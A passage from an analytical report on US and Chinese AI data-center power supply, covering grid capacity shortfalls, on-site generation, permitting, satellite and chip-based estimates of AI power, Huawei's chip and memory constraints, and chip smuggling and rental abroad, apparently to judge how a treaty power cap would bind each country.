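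These shortfalls are in megawatts of accredited capacity, PJM's version of firm capacity. PJM secured 149,182 MW for 2028, about 96 percent of the requirement. PJM points out that a shortfall of this size means thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts, but doesn't necessarily mean blackouts will happen.

FERC's June 2026 order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, cites PJM's forecast that data centers will account for 30 GW of the 32 GW growth in peak demand from 2024 to 2030. The capacity auction compares actual supply offers with forecast demand, and such forecasts change quickly. The Chicago utility ComEd told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier. Part of the shortage also comes from an increase in the reserve margin target, which rose from 17.7 to 20 percent in three years.

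The weak response from suppliers is more worrying than the shortfall. Prices had risen more than tenfold, yet the July auction drew only about 525 MW of new or enlarged capacity, down from 774 MW in the previous one, Utility Dive reported. There are at least two reasons. Regulators capped the price, which PJM says can reduce investment, and PJM held the auction 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more. A gas plant takes longer than 23 months to build. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) calls the present period a "transition gap" in which demand has temporarily outrun construction, but two auctions are too few to show whether the gap is temporary.

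### Forecasts of a national shortage

The national evidence is mostly forecasts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, found in its 2025 long-term assessment that 13 of 23 regions in the United States and Canada could run short of capacity within ten years. NERC gets its data from utilities and grid operators, so any phantom data centers in their forecasts end up in the assessment. NERC has also warned that connection delays make data center demand harder to predict, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

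SemiAnalysis calculates the headroom in each region, meaning the accredited capacity left over for new customers:

$$\text{headroom} = \text{accredited supply} - \text{peak demand} - \text{required reserves}$$

Its analysts track 40,000 American generating units, estimate when each new plant will open, and discount its capacity for breakdowns and weather. They expect accredited supply to grow by barely 15 GW a year at first and by more than 20 GW a year by the end of the decade. On their figures, national headroom is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027, which is consistent with the capacity auction results in PJM.

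The model's demand forecast is much less certain than its supply forecast, which depends mostly on plants already under construction. SemiAnalysis expects American companies to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If annual additions grew in a straight line between those years, they would total about 260 GW, more than half of the 500 GW the country now generates on average. That would take an extraordinary amount of construction, chips and money.

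Morgan Stanley has forecast that American data centers will need 70 GW more power through 2028 than the grid can supply. It expects on-site supply to cover 37 GW of that, leaving a shortage of 33 GW, so the size of the shortage depends heavily on what companies can build for themselves. It also depends on predicted demand, and will be smaller if developers build fewer data centers than expected.

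Several of these forecasters have a commercial interest in their forecasts. SemiAnalysis sells its models to investors and equipment makers, and Morgan Stanley earns fees when energy and technology companies raise money. Bloom Energy, which wrote an article about the "grid capacity crunch" in Utility Dive's collection, makes fuel cells for data centers that can't get grid power. PJM runs the auction and doesn't own power plants, so its results deserve more weight.

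### The case that power will not stop American AI

Epoch AI's December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* makes the opposing case. American electricity supply grew slowly for two decades mainly because demand did, so slow growth is weak evidence that the country cannot build. AI companies now have several ways to get more power, including on-site gas generators, solar panels with batteries, and agreements to cut their use when the grid is strained. None of these has to meet the whole need alone. Most cost more than ordinary grid power, but power is only around a tenth of the cost of an AI data center, so companies can afford a large premium. Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will raise costs without slowing American AI very much.

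*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, supports the cost step in this argument. Its financial model compares a data center's lifetime earnings and costs across countries. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW American site more than $500 million, or over 5 percent of its total value. Doubling the site's electricity price would cost less. (At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, doubling the price adds about $70 million a year.) Companies should therefore be willing to pay at least twice the going rate for power if doing so lets them open a year sooner.

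The Carnegie estimate is consistent with the rough chip prices used earlier. At $6 million per megawatt per year, idle chips for a 100 MW site lose about $600 million in value a year. The real loss may be smaller if the company learns of the delay early enough to install its chips elsewhere or order them later. SemiAnalysis puts the value of speed far higher, at up to $100 billion a year in revenue for each gigawatt that serves AI customers. For 100 MW that is up to $10 billion a year, about what the Carnegie model implies the whole site is worth over its lifetime. The SemiAnalysis figure is a leading AI company's revenue at today's prices, and it would fall if many competitors brought new capacity online at once.

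AI companies can outbid nearly everyone for electricity, but higher bids don't immediately increase the supply, because a turbine factory with a full order book can't deliver next month at any price. The companies can pay to move up the queue, or buy equipment that utilities don't want.

#### Cutting demand for a few hours

Flexible demand is in theory the fastest of these options, because it uses existing plants that stand idle outside peak hours. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University used past hourly demand on 22 large American grids to calculate how much constant new load each could take without exceeding its existing peak, if the new users cut back when demand was highest. Together, the grids could take 76 GW if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity use, which equals about 22 hours at full power. They could take 98 GW at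 0.5 percent and 126 GW at 1 percent.

Those 76 GW would cover Morgan Stanley's entire gap. But the calculation assumes that power can flow freely within each grid, whereas a site behind a congested line may get nothing. It also assumes that data centers will cut their use, or switch to batteries or generators, when the operator tells them to. That seems feasible for training, which can pause. It is harder for a company whose customers are waiting for answers, though it might move the work to another region for an evening. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free up tens of gigawatts but doubt that it will happen soon, because of contractual and regulatory barriers.

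### Generating power on site

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a data center generates on its own side of the utility's meter. It has grown from a rarity into a large industry in about two years. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (September 2026), Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders for AI sites, about 20 GW of it placed in the second quarter. These orders are binding contracts with manufacturers, and the count excludes hundreds of gigawatts that have only been announced.

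Firm orders for on-site power are about 25 times larger than operating capacity, which Holbrook and colleagues put at about 3 GW of IT power. They give that figure once as a forecast for the end of 2026 and once as capacity that already exists. Some of the orders will fail. Speculators have bought turbines without having a site for them, and in the second-hand market that has developed, one delivery slot sold for 16 percent more than the factory price, or 46 percent more with all costs included.

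Big turbines are sold out past 2030, so many companies have turned to piston engines and fuel cells, which utilities rarely want. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders has grown from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which was about to open in September, uses more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. This strongly supports Epoch AI's view that buyers with enough money find substitutes.

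An on-site power plant for a 1 GW data center typically costs about $5 billion. Developers who include on-site power often charge more than $20 billion per gigawatt for the building and plant together, and a million chips at $30,000 each would add another $30 billion, making the plant about a tenth of the total. The expense is still an obstacle for small developers. Applying for a grid connection once took a few million dollars, while an off-grid project needs large equipment deposits before any lender or tenant has committed.

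#### Permits, pipelines and engines

Air pollution rules are often the first cause of delay. Under federal law, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides usually faces a full review, which can add years. With good pollution controls, an engine might emit 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour. For 250 MW running all year:

$$250{,}000 \text{ kW} \times 8{,}760 \text{ h} \times 0.1 \text{ g/kWh} = 219 \text{ metric tons} \approx 241 \text{ US tons}$$

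A 1 GW plant at that rate would emit nearly four times the limit. In Dallas and Houston, where the air is already dirty, the limit is 25 tons, which a plant of about 26 MW would reach.

Project Jupiter, a campus Oracle plans in New Mexico, shows how permitting can hold up on-site power. The developer applied in November 2025 for two gas plants and asked for an emissions cap of 248.9 tons at one of them, just under the federal threshold. State officials found that limits so close to the threshold were impossible to enforce. After 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide. In August the state's Supreme Court halted the new permit proceeding, and in September it refused to lift the stay.

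The same project has no gas yet. Its pipeline was due to enter service on August 15, 2026, but the route still lacked approval by then. The pipeline company moved the date to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028.

Other projects go much faster. One developer in Texas got a standard permit for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in under four weeks, for a $900 fee. Texas also lets companies build pipelines within the state with little federal involvement, which is partly why so many off-grid sites are there. However, a permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built. At the Hubbard campus in Texas, the pending air permit covers 5,230 MW, but the contracted gas would power only about 750 MW.

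An off-grid plant has to handle the demand swings and equipment outages that a public grid would normally absorb. AI training makes power demand swing sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which strained the turbines so much that the company installed 150 MW of batteries. An isolated site also needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. Some companies avoid part of this cost by accepting more downtime. Meta designs many of its AI sites to run 99 percent of the time, which allows more than three days of outages a year.

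Workers may run short too. SemiAnalysis projects that American data center construction will be short 288,000 workers in 2027. Installing gas engines doesn't require boilermakers, of whom the country has only 10,200, but it does require electricians, who are also needed to build the data centers.

Solar panels and batteries need no air permits or gas pipelines. Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada on 12 MW of solar and used car batteries since June 2025, with the grid as backup. The site was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months. Nobody has done this at gigawatt scale, which would need a lot of land and storage.

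### New federal rules and local opposition

Federal regulators are trying to shorten the wait for grid power. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. The orders cover single sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines. According to White & Case, FERC wants connection studies to take no more than 60 to 90 days. Customers would have to commit money toward grid upgrades, and developers would have to disclose similar requests filed elsewhere, which should reduce speculative requests. Users could get service sooner by agreeing to limit how much power they draw from the grid when it is strained.

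Meanwhile, PJM had worked on a plan called "connect and manage". All large users could connect, but those without enough new supply of their own might have to cut their use before anyone else (PJM, 2026, July filing). The detailed version would have applied to sites of 50 MW or more that entered service after June 1, 2027, according to Power Magazine. FERC rejected most of it in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

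On November 16 the grid operators filed their answers to the June orders. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review. That is much longer than FERC's 90 days, but the review would replace two separate studies. PJM has also opened a fast track for at most ten power plant projects a year, with a study that takes about ten months. None of these changes speeds up the delivery of transformers or turbines, so they will probably have little effect before 2028.

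Texas, where most of the grid is outside FERC's authority, has moved further. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a data center with its own new generators can connect before the grid can serve it in full, if it accepts a limit on how much grid power it draws. A 1,000 MW site might never draw more than 100 MW from the grid. This would complicate a treaty, since an inspector who read only the utility's meter at such a site would miss at least nine-tenths of its power use at full load.

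States and towns keep control over land use and most permits, and some have used it to stop data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year in August 2025, and several counties in Georgia have adopted temporary moratoria. Residents object to noise, water use, pollution and higher electricity bills. In Ohio, the city of Hilliard appealed the air permit for 73 MW of fuel cells at an Amazon site. Opponents of xAI have gone to federal court over Mississippi's decision to let the company run turbines there without an air permit.

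So far, developers have mostly responded by moving. xAI put its second Memphis data center in Tennessee and the power plant for it just across the border in Mississippi, where state officials later approved 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW. A town's refusal delays one project by some months and hardly changes the national total. A ban in Texas or Virginia would have a larger effect, and the national moratorium that Senator Sanders has proposed would stop nearly all of this growth.

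### How much AI power the United States could supply

The estimate below adds up four sources of supply and counts each facility's total power. It assumes that 20 to 30 GW of American AI data centers are running at the end of 2026.

It uses SemiAnalysis's figure for new accredited grid capacity, about 15 GW a year, rising to 20 GW. That adds up to about 30 GW over 2027 and 2028, and 70 GW by the end of 2030. AI sites might get between a third and two-thirds of this capacity, since factories, homes and ordinary data centers also need power.

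On-site supply starts from about 3 GW and would reach 27 GW by the end of 2028 if it tripled each year. The low case is 10 GW, which allows for more trouble with permits and pipelines. For 2030, the high case assumes that all 75 GW of current orders are running. At 1.2 GW of generators per gigawatt of load, that supports roughly 60 GW of data centers. The low case assumes 25 GW. Flexible connections add at most 10 GW by 2028 and 25 GW by 2030, a third of Duke's lowest figure.

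| Gigawatts | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2026 | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 |
| New grid supply | 10 to 20 | 25 to 45 |
| New on-site supply | 7 to 24 | 22 to 57 |
| Flexible connections | 0 to 10 | 5 to 25 |
| Total | 37 to 84 | 72 to 157 |

The United States could therefore supply roughly 35 to 85 GW of AI power by the end of 2028 and 70 to 155 GW by the end of 2030. The midpoints are about 60 GW and 115 GW, and the extremes are unlikely because every source would have to fall short or succeed at once. The shares and success rates are judgments, and a different view of the on-site orders alone could change the 2030 total by 30 GW. These estimates cover only power, and companies may not have the chips or money to use all of it. Even the low figure for 2028 is above 30 GW, so a power shortage would probably not keep the United States under an equal cap at that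 level.

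## How much AI power each country runs, and what its chips get from it

Neither government publishes the total power of its country's AI data centers, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI produces most of the figures by studying satellite images of the buildings and counting the chips that manufacturers have sold.

### What satellites show

Epoch AI's analysts find sites through company announcements, news stories, permits and social media posts, and then buy satellite images of them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: large cooling units on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Cooling is the most informative, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that gets rid of it usually stands outdoors. The analysts count the units and their fans,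 look up how much heat similar products remove, and calculate:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

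The method can also go badly wrong. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. When the analysts know the number and type of chips at a site, they calculate its power from those instead, and they trust that result more. They estimate that about 80 percent of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 170 MW probably has between 120 and 240 MW.

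The largest American sites had reached about 1 GW by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. These figures are for full load and exclude cooling and other overhead, which add 20 to 40 percent under Epoch AI's default assumptions, so Colossus 2 as a whole may need about 1.3 GW.

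Satellite work still misses about half of the world's AI computing. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the database covered 44 percent, across 86 sites. By December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Sites under 100 MW probably account for most of the rest.

Coverage is worst in China. Permits are among the best sources on American sites but are much harder to find online in many other countries. Chinese substations are also often inside plain rectangular buildings, which makes them harder to identify. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Adding up known sites would therefore make the American lead look larger than it is.

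### Chips in China and the United States

Counting chips avoids this problem, since a chip in an unmarked building still appears in its maker's sales. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would have needed about 30 GW if they had all run at full load. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by the chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and losses. An Nvidia B200, rated at 1 kW, counts as 2.5 kW. The multiplier comes from one Nvidia server design, and Epoch extrapolated some sales for the last quarter of 2025. Some of the chips also did not yet have a data center to run in.

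Epoch AI uses customs records to work out how the world's chips are divided between countries. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's share of AI power is higher than its share of computing because its chips do less work per watt.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, gives the most detailed count for China. It lists chips by type and source, mostly up to the end of 2025. The power column below is a new estimate that multiplies each chip's rated power by Epoch AI's factor of 2.5. Ratings vary among the smaller Chinese designers' chips, so the estimate assumes 300 watts for each.

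| Chips in China | Number | H100-equivalents | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, legal until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1.5 GW |
| Other legal imports | 471,000 | 239,000 | 0.6 GW |
| Smuggled chips | uncertain | 452,000 | 0.7 GW |
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 1.7 GW |
| Other Chinese designers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | 0.9 GW |
| Total | | 1,820,000 | 5.4 GW |

China therefore had roughly 5 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2025. The total would be about 4 GW using the low end of all of ChinaTalk's ranges, and about 7.5 GW using the high end. More than a quarter of the power goes to the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. An H20 draws more than half as much power as an H100 but does arithmetic at only 15 percent of the speed.

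A Chinese official gave a similar total in a speech, putting the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual Chinese convention, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. A companion estimate by ChinaTalk started from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That matches the chip count plus the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk admits that the demand estimate involved a lot of guessing, so the close match is partly luck.

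The United States ran about 20 GW of AI power at the end of 2025. This estimate subtracts China's 5 GW from the world's 30 GW, leaving 25 GW for the countries that hold the other 90 percent of the world's AI computing. The United States holds 72 percent, which is four-fifths of the computing outside China, so its share of the 25 GW is about 20 GW. American AI power has grown so fast that even year-old figures are of little use. An older estimate in Modern Power Systems was only about 5 GW, with more than 50 GW expected by 2030.

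Epoch AI's site database gives a rough figure for late 2026. It puts the capacity of 99 tracked sites at 20.4 GW, including cooling. If those sites make up 46 percent of the world total, the world has about 44 GW, and the United States, with two-thirds of that, has about 30 GW. The confidence interval for coverage gives a US range of 17 to 45 GW. The 30 GW estimate is probably low, because sites missing from the database are likely to have older chips that need more power for the same computing.

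Chip sales support a somewhat higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At 1,200 watts each, the rating of a B300, they would need almost 18 GW with overhead. If two-thirds of that were in the United States, the American total would reach 32 GW. That total excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, but it includes some Nvidia chips that companies won't have installed by December. A reasonable estimate of American capacity at the end of 2026 is 30 to 40 GW.

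Data centers' average power draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. American AI sites would therefore draw 20 to 30 GW on average. A treaty would have to specify whether its cap applies to peak or average draw, since the choice changes the American figure by about 10 GW. American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if current growth continues, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

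### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, the electronics company that designs China's leading AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI data centers, in the Horinger New Area near Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Power should be easy to get there. Villages have made way for the new buildings.

Workers began clearing land there in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the construction in satellite images and treats moving cooling fans, water vapor over the towers and parked cars as signs that a building has started operating.

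| Date | Event | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 running | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 running | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The first building opened 20 months after land clearing began, which is about as fast as large American sites. The campus also has a northern zone, but the cooling equipment there is too small for AI. One unconfirmed report says Horinger could eventually have 50 buildings, but in August only one new building was under construction.

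Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put the site's computing at roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times the IT power, so most of the difference is in size, but not all of it. The rest comes from the chips. Dividing Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents by 7 percent gives the computing at Colossus 2:

$$\frac{81{,}000}{0.07} \approx 1{,}157{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

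Dividing each site's computing by its IT power then gives:

$$\text{Colossus 2: } \frac{1{,}157{,}000}{946} \approx 1{,}223 \text{ per MW} \qquad \text{Horinger: } \frac{81{,}000}{170} \approx 476 \text{ per MW}$$

$$\frac{1{,}223}{476} \approx 2.6$$

Colossus 2 therefore gets about 2.6 times as much computing from a megawatt. The ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 2.8 from the rounding of the 7 percent figure alone. All the inputs are for early November 2026. Epoch AI updated its Horinger page and its power ranking on November 6, the day it published the full report with the 7 percent comparison.

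Cottier and Bye also describe the campus as having up to 286 MW of IT power, but using that figure here would give the wrong ratio, 4.3. The 286 MW is probably what the four buildings due by the end of 2026 could draw with every rack full. Epoch AI assumes that only 76 percent of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, and 216 MW divided by 0.76 is 284 MW, close to the 286 MW figure.

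#### How far to trust the ratio

Nobody has measured the work done at either site. Epoch AI usually estimates a site's computing from its power and the specifications of the chips it probably contains, so the 2.6 figure mostly compares chip specifications. An error in the estimated size of either building would largely cancel out, but a wrong guess about the chips would not.

The chip specifications alone give a slightly smaller gap, with Nvidia's B200 doing 2.0 to 2.4 times as many operations per joule as Huawei's two main chips at Horinger. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives 2,250 billion 16-bit operations per joule for the B200, 1,142 billion for the Ascend 910C and 940 billion for the older 910B. The extra power at Horinger may go into networking, since Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many more of them over optical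 connections, which use a lot of electricity.

China as a whole has 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which need 5.4 GW, or about 340 per megawatt with cooling included. The rest of the world gets about 720 per megawatt, or about 2.1 times as many. Colossus 2 does better than the average because it is newer than most American sites.

The gap in performance per watt depends on the kind of work. Most frontier training now uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, which a B200 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so the gap for that work could be about fivefold. Writing out an answer depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. A 910C reads 3,200 gigabytes per second on 700 watts and a B200 reads 8,000 on 1,000 watts, so the B200 reads only 1.75 times as much per watt. If its power were limited, China would lose less from its chips' inefficiency by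 serving customers than by training new models.

Huawei's software, CANN, further limits its Ascend chips in practice. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Single chips did better in DeepSeek's tests, where a 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance, or about 80 percent of the 910C's rated performance.

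#### The gap is growing

Horinger's next building will probably get less computing from each megawatt than its current ones. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to use Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips and to add 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 MW, or 274 per megawatt. That would lower the campus average to about 400. These figures are based on 8-bit arithmetic, so they leave out the fast 4-bit mode that both the 950DT and Nvidia's current chips have.

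Since 2024, the record for computing in a single data center has doubled every seven months (3.3 times a year), and the record for power has doubled every ten months (2.3 times a year). The record-setting sites have therefore gained about 43 percent more computing per megawatt each year. If that continued until early 2028, the best American site would get nearly five times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. That would widen the gap faster, but manufacturers choose such comparisons to flatter their products.

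### Why China has too few chips

China can't make up for weak chips by running more of them, because it doesn't have enough. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough to meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). That shortage exists regardless of what Huawei's customers pay for power.

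American export controls cause most of the shortage. Since October 2022 they have barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. They also keep advanced chipmaking machines out of the country, which holds back SMIC, the company that manufactures most of Huawei's processors. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, will fit about 224 million into the same area of Nvidia's Rubin chips. In 2025 fewer than half of SMIC's most advanced chips reportedly worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

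Even so, SMIC could probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis calculated that making millions of Ascend processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) a month would take at most 20,000 wafers. It conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone chips and other products compete for those wafers, but that competition doesn't explain the shortage.

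#### High-bandwidth memory

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Ordinary memory can't supply data fast enough for many AI tasks, so an AI chip without HBM spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply Nvidia with HBM. American rules stopped exports of HBM to China around the start of 2025.

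Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), expects Huawei to use up the last of them in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output for the year shows how much the company still depends on old stocks and substitutes:

| Huawei chips made in 2026 | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
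| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power. Only about one in six Huawei chips uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

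That fraction should rise quickly. CXMT, China's biggest memory manufacturer, used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and may use 100,000 by the end of 2028. Yet Epoch AI expects a Huawei that relied on Chinese HBM alone to produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The calculation separates the amount of memory each company can get from the computing it attaches to each gigabyte:

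$$\text{output gap} = \text{gap in usable HBM} \times \text{gap in computing per gigabyte}$$

$$2026: \; 73 \times 2.7 \approx 197 \qquad\qquad 2028: \; 11 \times 9 \approx 99$$

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and by 2028 it would have only 11 times as much. But Nvidia's chips would by then do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, up from 2.7. China would be solving its memory problem while falling further behind in processors, and the total gap would shrink only by half. (The 197-fold gap for 2026 covers only chips with Chinese HBM. Counting all of Huawei's chips, the gap is about 25-fold.)

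These forecasts are sensitive to small delays. Epoch AI treats CXMT's wafer numbers as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate for chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 by a factor of four. A faster start at CXMT would mostly bring forward chips that Epoch AI expects in 2027. The 2028 comparison with Nvidia is also uncertain because Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory its next chip, Rubin Ultra, will have. But the gap stays above twentyfold even at the edges of Epoch AI's error ranges.

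#### Huawei's plans to 2031

Huawei's published roadmap has a new generation of Ascend chips every year: the 960 in 2027, the 970 in late 2028, the 980 in 2029 and the 990 in 2030. The company aims to double performance with each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package, which also uses more power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026, but the company still has to secure enough memory chips to meet it.

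The long-term plan is LogicFolding, Huawei's name for stacking layers of processor circuits on top of each other. By 2031 Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process, far beyond anything SMIC can print in one layer. It is starting with phone chips because small dies contain fewer defects. If defects fall evenly on a wafer, the fraction of dies that work drops exponentially with their area:

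$$Y_2 = Y_1^{A_2/A_1} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad 0.70^{800/137} \approx 0.12$$

When 70 percent of phone-sized dies (137 square millimeters) work, only 12 percent of AI dies (800 square millimeters) do. A two-layer stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work, compared with just over 1 percent of the AI stacks. Testing each die before stacking would avoid much of this waste but complicate manufacturing. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made on a much better process.

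Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Under a power cap, the United States would therefore probably get more computing than China from each megawatt for as long as the export controls last.

### Imports, smuggling and renting

The quickest way for China to get more AI computing is to buy it, and US policy on selling it chips has changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic and has more memory. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the new rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. That many would provide more computing than Huawei makes in 2026. At 700 watts each, plus overhead as estimated by Epoch AI, they would need 1.75 GW.

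CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, considered the sale of three million H200 chips to China, which would give the country more computing than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The chips would need about 5 GW, doubling the AI power China had at the end of 2025. Both figures reflect what licenses might permit. Actual deliveries would also depend on what the Chinese government lets its companies buy.

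Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. Epoch AI's median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all the computing in China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's median is 452,000. Its median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

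Some of the evidence comes from dealers in China, through interviews, sale contracts and photographs of chips. Epoch AI warns that this may cover the same chips as evidence from smugglers. Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference of roughly $3 billion would buy about 75,000 Nvidia chips at $40,000 each, so this route alone can't account for the total.

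Smuggled memory could also help Huawei, but its effect would be limited. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, only 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, and American rules have done little to prevent it. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, gives the same figure for 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027, more than all the chips inside China at the end of 2025. Distance seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from training large models on these chips, though ChinaTalk thinks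 it might, because a cluster in Malaysia trains a model just as fast for a company in Beijing as for a local one. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may still get in the way.

Chips rented abroad are a serious problem for a cap that counts data centers by territory. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would fall under neither the Chinese nor the US limit. Most of these rented chips are also recent Nvidia models, which do more computing per megawatt than anything Huawei makes. American companies own data centers abroad too, so counting by owner would raise both countries' totals.

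### Empty racks

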